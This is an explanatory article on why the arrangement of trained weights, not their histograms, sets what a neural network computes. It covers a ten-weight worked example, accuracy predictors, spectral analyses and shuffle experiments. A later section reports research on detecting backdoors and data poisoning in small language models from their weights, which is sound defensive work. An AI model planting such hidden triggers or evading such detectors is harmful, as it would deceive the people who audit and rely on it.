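# How the arrangement of trained neural network weights determines what a network computes

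## What a weight histogram leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a code for each word in a sentence. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and repeats these steps to produce its output, which is also a set of numbers. A training procedure usually sets the weights by starting with random values and repeatedly adjusting them to make the outputs slightly better. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network outputs for any input.

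The weights are an obvious place to look for what a network does. A large language model has billions of them, so it is natural to summarize them with a histogram and a few averages. A histogram shows how many weights have each value but not where each weight is in the network. What the network computes depends mostly on which parts each weight connects and on how the weights multiply together from one layer to the next.

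### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds one number at a time. Each connection between two units has a weight. The network multiplies the sending unit's number by that weight, and the receiving unit adds up the products from all its connections. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a grid with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. To run a layer, the network multiplies the list of the sending units' numbers (a vector) by this matrix.

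If layers only multiplied their inputs by matrices, adding layers would not let a network compute anything new, because two matrices in a row have the same effect as their product. Networks therefore put a nonlinear step between layers. The simplest one in common use is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0.

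Any matrix can be split into independent channels. Each channel measures how much of one pattern is present in the input, multiplies that by a fixed strength, and adds the result to the output along one direction. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, and the input patterns and output directions are its singular vectors. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value passes on a single number about its input, however many entries the matrix has.

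Ablation means removing part of a network, or setting it to zero, to see what changes. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores a connection by the average change in loss (the measure of error that training reduces) when that connection is removed.

Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that share a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes back by adding its result. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. A head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it moves. Multilayer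 perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time, applying a matrix, a nonlinear step and another matrix.

### Values and positions

Marginal statistics are summaries of weight values that do not depend on where each weight sits, such as the histogram, mean or variance of a layer. Arrangement is the information they leave out, which is which weight connects which units, and so how weights line up within and across layers. Behaviour is the input-output function the network computes.

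Networks trained for very different jobs can have weight histograms of nearly the same shape. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) examined nine large models for language, images or both, and found bell curves centred almost exactly on zero nearly everywhere. One of their measures was kurtosis, which gauges how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a perfect bell curve. After they trimmed the extreme values, the language model LLaMA-7B averaged 3.02, and SAM, which outlines objects in photographs, averaged 3.26.

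*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing language models, found much the same in the Llama family. In every layer of Llama-2-7B, five of the seven kinds of weight matrix fit a bell curve to within 1%, by a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The query and key matrices fit least closely and had slightly heavier tails.

This doesn't yet prove that the arrangement of the weights determines what the network computes. The small departures from the bell curve might carry the information, or a given histogram might allow only a few arrangements, all of which compute roughly the same thing. A network small enough to check exhaustively shows that the second explanation doesn't hold in general.

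### A network with ten weights

The network comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described in January 2026. One family of these models has the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence of two numbers, that means finding the position of the smaller one. ARC trained a ten-weight network to do this, and it errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC then wrote a cleaner network by hand that never errs.

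The hand-built network is recurrent: it takes in one number at a time and keeps a running state, here in two hidden units, A and B, which start at zero. At each step it multiplies the current state by the hidden matrix, adds the new number times the input weights, and applies a ReLU to each unit. After the last number, it multiplies the state by the output matrix to get two scores, one for each position in the sequence. The position with the higher score is the network's answer. All ten weights are +1 or −1:

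- the input weights are +1 to A and −1 to B;
- the hidden matrix has rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1);
- the output matrix has rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

Call the two numbers x0 and x1. After the first one, A holds ReLU(x0) and B holds ReLU(−x0). One of the two is always zero, yet nothing is lost, because A minus B is exactly x0 whatever its sign. The first row of the hidden matrix, (−1, +1), computes B minus A, which is −x0. The second row computes A minus B, which is x0. Then the second number arrives and adds x1 to the first total and −x1 to the second. After the ReLUs,

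A = ReLU(x1 − x0) and B = ReLU(x0 − x1).

The units now hold the difference between the two numbers, in A if the second number is larger and in B if the first is. The first output score is A − B, which equals x1 − x0, and the second is x0 − x1, so the network picks the position of the smaller number. With inputs 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

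Swapping the two rows of the output matrix, so that they read (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), exchanges the two scores. The network then picks the larger number every time, which is always the wrong answer. But the input layer still has one +1 and one −1, and the other two layers still have two of each, so every histogram, mean and variance is unchanged.

By contrast, setting the top-left entry of the hidden matrix to zero visibly changes that layer's histogram, which now contains a zero. This ablation stops A from feeding back into itself, but it barely changes the network's behaviour. The network errs only when both numbers are positive and x1 lies between half of x0 and x0, which happens about 5% of the time if the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Comparing histograms would therefore wrongly suggest that this edit affects behaviour more than the previous one.

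Singular values don't distinguish these arrangements either, although they generally depend on arrangement. Put two +1s and two −1s into a two-by-two matrix in any order and the singular values are always 2 and 0. Each version of the hidden matrix therefore passes on one number about the state, at the same strength. Only the singular vectors differ. A version that passes on A minus B lets the network recover x0, but one that passes on A plus B lets it recover only the absolute value of x0. Without the sign of its first input, the network can't reliably compare that input with the second.

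### All seventy-two arrangements

The two input weights can be arranged in 2 ways, the hidden weights in 6 and the output weights in 6, which gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 arrangements with identical histograms in every layer. This is few enough to measure the accuracy of each one. We draw both inputs independently from a standard normal distribution and settle any tie between the network's scores with a coin toss. The point (x0, x1) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of a right answer is the fraction of directions in which the network is right.

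Swapping the labels of hidden units A and B doesn't change the output, so every arrangement with input weights (−1, +1) is equivalent to one with (+1, −1), and only half of them need checking. The table gives the accuracy for input weights (+1, −1), where abs(x0) is the absolute value of x0. It omits the two output matrices with identical rows, which always give both positions the same score, so a coin flip decides every answer and the accuracy is 50%.

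| Hidden matrix rows | A and B after two inputs | Output (+1, −1), (−1, +1) | Output (−1, +1), (+1, −1) | Output (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | Output (−1, −1), (+1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1), (+1, −1) | ReLU(x1 − x0), ReLU(x0 − x1) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| (+1, −1), (−1, +1) | ReLU(x1 + x0), ReLU(−x1 − x0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | ReLU(x1 + abs(x0)), ReLU(−x1 − abs(x0)) | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
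| (−1, −1), (+1, +1) | ReLU(x1 − abs(x0)), ReLU(abs(x0) − x1) | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| (+1, −1), (+1, −1) | ReLU(x1 + x0), ReLU(x0 − x1) | 75% | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| (−1, +1), (−1, +1) | ReLU(x1 − x0), ReLU(−x1 − x0) | 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The 75% in the third row comes from the lost sign. With that hidden matrix and the original output matrix, the first score beats the second whenever x1 is greater than −abs(x0). If x0 is negative, −abs(x0) equals x0, so the network makes the right comparison. If x0 is positive, the network compares x1 with −x0 instead of x0, and it gives the wrong answer whenever x1 is between the two. Those points fill a 90-degree wedge, a quarter of the full circle.

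In the fifth row, the output matrix gives the second position the higher score whenever either hidden unit is active. Always answering "second" would be right half the time. But both units are inactive when x0 is negative and larger in absolute value than x1, which happens for a quarter of inputs. The scores then tie, and the answer is chosen at random. The right answer for these inputs is always "first", so the random choice is correct for half of them, which raises the accuracy from 50% to 62.5%.

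Doubling the counts to include the other placement of the input weights gives the full tally:

| Accuracy | Arrangements out of 72 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 62.5% | 4 |
| 50% | 44 |
| 37.5% | 4 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 0% | 2 |

The two perfect arrangements are the same network with its hidden units relabelled. The second has input weights (−1, +1), output rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the same hidden matrix as the first. Flipping either the input weights or the output rows of the original network ruins it, but flipping both leaves a network that works perfectly. Whether an output matrix is right therefore depends on the layers before it.

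The tally is also symmetrical, because swapping the output rows turns every right answer into a wrong one and leaves ties alone. The average accuracy over all 72 arrangements is therefore exactly 50%. Someone who knew only each layer's histogram, and treated the arrangements as equally likely, would estimate the network's accuracy at 50%, the same as someone who had never seen the weights.

This example is extreme because it has only ten weights, all +1 or −1. It shows that networks with the same weight histogram can get every answer right, every answer wrong, or many scores in between. It doesn't show that histograms are useless for every purpose, or that randomly rearranging a large network's weights would produce scores close to these.

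### What it would mean to recover behaviour from weights

The derivation above recovers the ten-weight network's behaviour completely, because it turns the weights into a formula for the scores that holds for every pair of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard for networks in general. It counts a network's decision-making as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals such as controlling it better. This definition is fairly generous, since a researcher could meet it by finding a way to steer a model without being able to predict what it will do next.

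Researchers break reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals. The first step is trivial in a network with two hidden units, but it may be the hardest in a large network. Single units there often respond to several unrelated things, so treating each unit as a separate part works poorly.

ARC asks for something narrower and easier to score. It considers a trained model's success explained when someone can produce a mechanistic estimate, which is a number for the model's average performance deduced from its structure rather than extrapolated from runs on sample inputs. Such estimates can be bad. If a model has to choose among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis, just as 50% was for the shuffled network. The derivation for the hand-built network gives 100%,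 and the improvement over the initial estimate comes from studying how the weights are arranged.

Testing the network on a thousand random pairs would also have suggested that it is always right, with much less thought, but that conclusion would rest on the sample rather than on the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that takes strings of n bits as input. A rough argument from the model's structure suggests an average output of 0, and then the model outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. An ordinary sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100 divided by 2 to the power n, the number of possible inputs, because it has found nothing in the structure that connects those hundred inputs to the rest. That answer is perverse for everyday purposes, but ARC is concerned with rare failures. If a model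 does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a sample of a million will very probably miss it. ARC hopes that an estimator working from the weights could estimate the risk before anyone has seen an example.

None of this requires a person to understand the explanation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is motivated by the hope that people might one day read a network much as they read a computer program. ARC expects the full explanation of most networks to be too complicated for that, perhaps as long as the list of weights itself, and wants an algorithm to do the reading. An explanation of ten weights can be both correct and simple enough for a person to understand, but with billions of weights, a correct explanation may not be one that people can understand.

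## Judging what weight statistics say about a network

A histogram of the weights leaves out their arrangement but can still be useful. Given a large collection of trained networks, researchers can predict a new network's accuracy from a few dozen summary statistics of its weights. Other statistics show how far training has moved a weight matrix from its random starting point. The claim that such statistics reveal what a network computes is much stronger than either result and needs different evidence.

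### Predicting accuracy without running the network

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, called the Small CNN Zoo. Each network has three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, and one ordinary layer at the end, with 4,970 weights in total. The researchers trained about 30,000 networks on each of four tasks: recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), objects and animals in grayscale photographs (CIFAR-10), and grayscale house numbers (SVHN). For each network, they randomly chose the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights, the share of training images used and several other settings.

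They then reduced each network to 56 numbers. For each of the four layers, they computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the weights, and did the same for the biases (constants added to each unit's total). A method based on decision trees learned to predict test accuracy from these numbers on half of the networks, and the researchers tested it on the other half. R squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was between 0.984 and 0.993 on the four tasks. With only seven statistics for the network as a whole, it was 0.91 to 0.96. Predictions from the full list of raw weights were slightly worse than those from the 56 statistics, perhaps because the prediction methods couldn't compute percentiles from the weights.

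An R squared this high partly reflects how much the networks differ in accuracy. Many networks in the Zoo score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, while the best reach 56%. If the accuracies in a collection have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an R squared of 0.984 means a typical error of about 1.9 points. Errors of that size would be worse than guessing the average in a collection of good networks whose accuracies differ by only a point or so. Part of the prediction task is also easy. Unterthiner and colleagues found that, among CIFAR-10 networks trained with two popular optimizers, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network that had failed to learn and above 0.1 in all the others.

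The predictors ranked networks reasonably well on tasks they were not fitted to, although the accuracies they predicted were often far off. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, and equals 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.85 and 0.93 when predictors were tested on the task they were fitted to, and between 0.60 (from house numbers to digits) and 0.80 (from digits to photographs) when they were tested on a different task. On 216 much larger networks trained on colour photographs, tau between the predictions and test accuracy fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

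Because all 56 numbers are marginal statistics, the predictor must give a network the same score after the weights within its layers are scrambled. Even the predictions made from raw weights depended little on their order. When Unterthiner and colleagues permuted the weights within a convolutional layer, the predicted accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points on average. The method works because nobody had scrambled the networks in the collection. Training produces only a small fraction of the possible arrangements, and among the networks it produces, accuracy and weight statistics vary together. A similar predictor fitted to properly trained copies of the ten-weight network would also predict 100% accuracy for the version with its output rows swapped, which is always wrong.

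The arrangement of the weights does contain some information about accuracy. To use it, a predictor has to allow for the fact that relabelling hidden units permutes the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next without changing the function. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes predictors that give the same answer however the hidden units are labelled. Each step combines a weight with sums over the rows and columns connected to it, in its own matrix and in the neighbouring ones, so relabelling the units only relabels the sums. On the Small CNN Zoo, these predictors reached a tau of 0.934 for photographs and 0.931 for house numbers, compared with 0.915 and 0.843 for a predictor based on weight statistics. The gain is substantial for house numbers but small for photographs, where simple statistics had already captured most of what could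 be predicted.

### Singular values and the marks of training

Singular values depend on how the weights line up within a matrix, so they can show things that a histogram can't. Random matrix theory supplies the baseline. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and fill it with independent random numbers whose mean is 0 and whose standard deviation is σ. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that nearly all its singular values lie between

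a = σ(√n − √m) and b = σ(√n + √m),

and that their density at a value s in this range is √((b² − s²)(s² − a²)) / (πmσ²s).

A random matrix with 900 rows, 3,600 columns and a standard deviation of 0.01 has singular values from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose we give each row and column a sign, then add 0.001 to each weight whose row and column signs match and subtract 0.001 from the rest. Each weight moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the whole matrix rises by only 0.5%, so the histogram looks the same. But together the changes form a single channel of strength 0.001 × √(900 × 3,600) = 1.8, which raises the largest singular value to about 1.9, more than twice the upper limit for a random matrix.

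Trained language models contain many such outliers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the matrices of three models (BERT, Pythia and Llama) with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The attention heads' query matrices had large outliers in all three, while their output matrices stayed much closer to the random range. To check whether the outliers were related to the data, the researchers ran text through the models and found the main directions in which each layer's inputs varied. These directions matched the input patterns of the outlying channels much better than those of the channels inside the random range. An outlier is therefore good evidence that training created structure in that channel, but the researchers needed real inputs to establish what the channel responds to.

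### Ranking models by the tail of the spectrum

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have built a more ambitious theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, on these spectra. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) applied it to hundreds of published models without using any training or test data.

The researchers square the singular values of each weight matrix and plot them in a histogram. In trained networks the histogram often has a long tail of large values, to which they fit a power law, with the density at a value λ proportional to λ to the power −α. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 when α = 2 and by 16 when α = 4, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The theory predicts that models with heavier tails are better, because their weights are correlated over a wider range of scales. To score a whole model, the researchers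 either average α over the layers or use "weighted alpha", which multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest squared singular value before averaging.

Weighted alpha ranked a series of 19 image models with a tau of 0.89 in magnitude, against 0.79 for two simpler measures of weight size. The shorter series, of five ResNet models and four DenseNet models, provide weak evidence because all the measures ranked them perfectly, including a plain sum of squared weights. The ResNet models differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are more accurate, so any number that changes steadily with depth would also have ranked them perfectly. Martin and colleagues found that the plain average of α was worse at ranking models within a series but better at telling well-trained models from poorly trained ones. They also warn that the fitted exponent becomes imprecise outside the range of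 about 2 to 4.

*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory to a harder test by tracking the spectra of large language models with the OLMo 2 design during training. After 20 billion tokens, the attention heads had begun to develop the power-law tail that the theory predicts. By 100 billion, their spectra had acquired outliers and narrow peaks that a power law describes badly. The MLP layers kept the tail, but the power law fit less well as the models improved. The researchers concluded that a model needs a power-law tail to improve, but that having one isn't enough.

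They also tested whether the exponent identifies which attention heads matter. After training a model further on mathematics, they returned its heads to their earlier weights one after another and measured how much mathematical ability remained. Choosing the order by α, or by how well the power law fitted, worked about as well as choosing it at random. This result counts against using the exponent to find where in a model an ability lies. The exponent could still be useful for comparing whole models, which is what Martin and colleagues set out to do, because an average over many layers can be informative even if the exponent of a single head is not.

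### Removing and transplanting singular values

Removing channels from a matrix shows more directly which parts of the spectrum the network uses. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of every matrix in Pythia into tenths, set one tenth to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, as expected. But in the up- and down-projection matrices of the MLP layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

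In a matrix that isn't square, the random range starts above zero, so every channel begins with some strength. Training can therefore store information by weakening a channel as well as by strengthening one, and a channel pushed below the random range is as much an outlier as one above it.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, makes the smallest singular values matter more. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy was about the same as usual. When they fine-tuned the model first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. An earlier group that found small singular values essential had fine-tuned its models before pruning, and Staats and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether these values can safely be discarded.

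Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a different view of the weak channels in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*. They found that fine-tuning leaves most singular values and the leading singular vectors nearly unchanged. Putting the original vectors back into a fine-tuned BERT made almost no difference, but replacing them with random vectors clearly hurt performance. They argue that the weakest channels contribute little, and adapted a related model to new tasks quite successfully by adjusting only how its strongest channels combine. The two findings are compatible if a model can adapt through its strongest channels alone but ordinary fine-tuning also uses the weak ones. Only the removal experiment tests what an ordinarily fine-tuned model depends on.

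A model's abilities can also change while its singular values stay the same. Borodin and colleagues took models that had trained further on a specialized subject and restored their singular values from before that training, while keeping the new singular vectors. Performance didn't change. Comparing only the two spectra would have given little sign that the model had learned anything. The training had changed which directions the channels read and wrote, and these directions matter even more when one matrix feeds into the next.

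### Weights that training barely moves

The sign of a weight is its simplest statistic, and in trained networks the signs look random. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) replaced each weight in several trained models with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The singular values of the resulting matrices were almost indistinguishable from those of random sign matrices, so the signs are very hard to compress. But when they tracked a transformer through training, most weights kept their initial sign, which suggests that the signs look random largely because they were randomly initialized.

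Training changes a weight in small steps, so the weight has to pass close to zero to change sign, and a weight that has moved well away from zero rarely comes back. Sakai and Ichikawa proved that, if no single step is large enough to jump across the region near zero, the probability of k or more full sign changes is at most h × g^(k − 1). Here h is the probability that a weight ever gets close to zero after first being clearly away from it, and g is an upper limit on the probability that it returns after moving away again. If h is a tenth and g is a twentieth, at most one weight in 200 changes sign two or more times. In models from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, both h and g fell as the models grew.

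The signs still matter. Training could start the ten-weight network with either of its two workable sets of input signs, leave those signs unchanged, and adjust the output weights to suit them. The input signs would then reveal a lot about the initialization but, on their own, nothing about the task, and the finished network would still depend on them.

Lazy training is the extreme case, in which each weight of a very wide network hardly moves but the function changes greatly. Suppose an output is the sum of a million inputs, each +1 or −1 and multiplied by its own weight, divided by 1,000. If the weights are random with a standard deviation of 1, the output will typically be about 1 in size. If every weight then moves by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 1. That is as much as its typical size, although each weight has moved by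 only a thousandth of a standard deviation, too little to show in a histogram of the weights.

Staats and colleagues produced lazy training in a modest network by multiplying its output scores by 15 before converting them into probabilities, so that tiny changes in the weights had large effects. The lazy network classified 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53% for a network trained normally. Removing the smallest fifth of the singular values barely affected the normal network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's.

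They then froze the first two layers of another network at their random initial values and trained only the rest. The network reached 46% accuracy. When they removed most of the singular values in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance, while a fully trained network treated the same way still scored 50%. The later layers had learned to work with the particular random values in the frozen layers. A matrix with a perfectly random spectrum was therefore probably not changed by training, but deleting it may still ruin the network's accuracy.

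### From reading statistics to reading the function

Much of the research on predictors that take weights as input has aimed to recover training settings and test performance, as Atkinson (2024) noted in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. Zhou and colleagues also worked with small networks that each store a single picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, and tried to tell from the weights what the picture showed. For handwritten digits, the predictors that respect relabelling were right 93% of the time. An ordinary network given the same weights was right only 14.5% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. It would have had to learn that many different-looking lists of weights describe the same function.

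Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000. They first trained it to simulate these small transformers. When it had to simulate an MLP layer in a single step, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach without using that layer's weights. When it instead did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code handled all the other steps, the combined system predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy.

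They then trained a version to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as dead units or unusually strong attention matrices, and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The training examples contained no backdoors. The table compares the oracle with a hand-made statistic based on the attention layer's value and output matrices. Each score is the probability that a network with a backdoor is rated more suspicious than a clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

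| Backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to keep common statistics normal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger in the first position, weakly trained | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle's advantage is that it keeps working when the type of backdoor changes. But Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged a fifth of the clean networks. Starting from the version that could already simulate transformers made detection worse overall (0.73 instead of 0.81), because most of the questions were about weight statistics and didn't require following a computation.

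General-purpose language models can also notice a pattern in weights without knowing what it does. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. For networks stopped after three training steps, it correctly inferred from statistics that they had trained for about three steps. One sound clue was a stored average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so a value near 0.729 (0.9 cubed) suggests three steps.

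The model's descriptions of what the networks did were much less reliable. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicles took numbers that normally belong to animals. The model correctly grouped related outputs but named them in the standard order, so it labelled automobile and truck as deer and horse. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". These tests don't show that the task is impossible with better tools, because most were single runs and following 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader.

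Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had more success with networks that play simple video games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the game correctly every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Much of the answer was in the first layer, though, because a plot of its weights shows roughly where each kind of object appears on the screen. In a network trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes but mistook the action that hits the moles for one the player avoids.

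The same researchers asked Astra which of two small language models had been poisoned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten attempts. It based its choice on a few rarely used tokens whose weights looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. It mistook those tokens for the trigger, and it never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned model would do.

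## Shuffling and resampling weights to find what carries the function

A trained network and a scrambled copy of it have the same marginal statistics, so finding out whether they behave alike requires running the scrambled copy. In a shuffle test, the experimenter chooses a statistic, randomly rearranges the weights in a way that preserves it, and measures how much performance drops. If the network works as well as before, the statistic and the architecture were enough to produce its function. If performance falls to chance, the function depended on something the shuffle destroyed.

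The statistic an experimenter wants to preserve determines where the weights may move. Shuffling weights across the whole network preserves only the overall histogram, while shuffling within layers preserves each layer's histogram. Swapping only weights with the same sign also preserves the pattern of signs. Some statistics, such as how a unit's weights vary together, are lost in any ordinary shuffle. To test those, the experimenter resamples the weights by fitting a probability distribution to the trained ones and drawing new ones from it.

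A single shuffle isn't enough, because results vary between shuffles. Of the ten-weight network's 72 arrangements, two are always right and two are always wrong. A shuffle is also a large change. If a layer's weights average zero and have a standard deviation of s, shuffling them typically changes each weight by about 1.4s (√2 times s). Almost any change of that size might ruin a network, so a careful experiment also measures the effect of random noise of the same size.

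Researchers can test the altered network by running it as it is, which shows whether it still computes the function, or by training it further, which shows only whether the altered weights are a good starting point. A network that fails the first test completely can still train unusually well.

### The pairing of incoming and outgoing weights

A network with one hidden layer shows exactly what a shuffle can destroy. Give each hidden unit a list of incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a, and scale the output so that it is an average over the units:

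f(x) = E[a ReLU(w·x)].

Here w·x is the unit's total input and E is the average over all hidden units. An average of products equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

f(x) = E[a] E[ReLU(w·x)] + Cov(a, ReLU(w·x)).

The covariance is positive when the units that respond most strongly to x tend to have the largest outgoing weights. Shuffling the outgoing weights among the units preserves both layers' histograms and each unit's incoming weights, but it removes any systematic relationship between a and w. In a wide network, the covariance therefore shrinks towards zero and the output tends to E[a] E[ReLU(w·x)].

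Suppose the input is a single number x, half the units have w = 1 and a = 1, and the other half have w = −1 and a = −1. The network then outputs x/2 for every x. The outgoing weights average zero, so the shuffled network outputs roughly zero for any input. With 10,000 units, its output is typically about 1% of the original's size.

If the average outgoing weight isn't zero, the shuffled network keeps a little of its function. When the incoming weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, E[ReLU(w·x)] is about 0.4s times the length of x, so the network can respond to the overall size of an input but not to its pattern. In a classifier, each unit has one outgoing weight for each class. After the shuffle, every class's score is its average outgoing weight times the same number, so the same class scores highest for every input, and accuracy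 is 10% when there are ten equally common classes.

This argument assumes that the learned covariance is much larger than the leftover noise. In lazy training, where each weight barely moves, the two are about the same size. A shuffle still destroys the learned function in this case, but it leaves a random function instead of a nearly flat one.

The formula also shows that a wide two-layer network would compute almost the same function if we replaced all its units with new ones drawn from the joint distribution of w and a, because the average would barely change. The function therefore depends on the statistics of the weights, specifically on which values of w and a tend to occur together.

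### Running trained networks with altered layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) altered trained image classifiers one layer at a time and ran them without retraining. They either restored a layer to the random values it had before training or gave it new random values from the same distribution. The two sets of values have the same histogram apart from chance differences, so comparing the results tests whether the particular arrangement of random values matters.

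Their simplest network recognized handwritten digits using three hidden layers of 256 units. Replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer's weights to their values from before training also reduced accuracy a lot, but resetting any later layer had little effect. As in the frozen-layer experiment by Staats and colleagues, the rest of the network had adapted to one particular set of random numbers, so another set from the same distribution was useless. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether undoing those changes would reduce accuracy.

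The new values followed the starting distribution and not the histogram of the trained weights, so some of the damage in the first layer could come from the change in statistics. That change can't explain the results for the later layers, because the original random values followed the same starting distribution and worked well.

The results were different for ResNets, which are image networks made of blocks, most of which add their output to an unaltered copy of their input. Many of these blocks could be set to new random values, as well as to their original ones, with little harm to the network. But the network may hardly need these blocks, so this doesn't show that a block's histogram contains its function. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of the blocks from ResNet-50 and trained what was left on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 9.2%, compared with 8.4% for the full network. An experimenter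 who finds that a network still works after part of it is shuffled should therefore also try deleting that part.

Robustness also depends on the difficulty of the task. Resetting one block of ResNet-50 to its original random values raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 9.8% on average. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the error rate rose from 34.7% to 38.5%. Testing one layer at a time can also make a network look more robust than it is. In the 152-layer version, resetting all the individually robust layers together gave poor results, although resetting a different selection of about half the layers worked much better.

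The converse experiment is to fix the values of the weights and train only which connections to keep. In *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020), every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign, and training could only remove connections. Removing less than 8% of them was enough for 96.8% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.9% when training could adjust every weight. Each layer's histogram had two large spikes, one for each sign, and a small one at zero. Removing different connections, with the same number of each sign, would have given an identical histogram, so everything the network learned was in the choice of which connections to remove.

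### Training after a shuffle

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) used shuffles to study what a network gains in its first few hundred training steps. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest 20% of its weights, returned the rest to their values from an early step, and repeated the process. With 16.8% of its weights left, the network could train to full accuracy if those weights started from their values at step 500 or later, but it did worse if they started from their values at step 0.

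Shuffling the weights from step 500 or step 2,000 within each layer before training removed this advantage, leaving the pruned network no better than one started from its original random values. So after a few hundred steps, the useful part of what the network had gained was already in the arrangement of its weights. When Frankle and colleagues preserved the signs by swapping only weights with the same sign within each layer, the network regained a little of the advantage with weights from step 500 and much more with those from step 2,000.

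Some of the damage came from the size of the change. Across all the alterations, including added random noise, larger changes went with lower final accuracy (correlations of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000). Shuffling within individual filters (the small grids in a convolutional layer) did slightly less damage than shuffling whole layers, but it also changed the weights less. Size didn't explain all the damage, though, because when the signs from one step were combined with the magnitudes from another, changes of similar size led to quite different accuracies.

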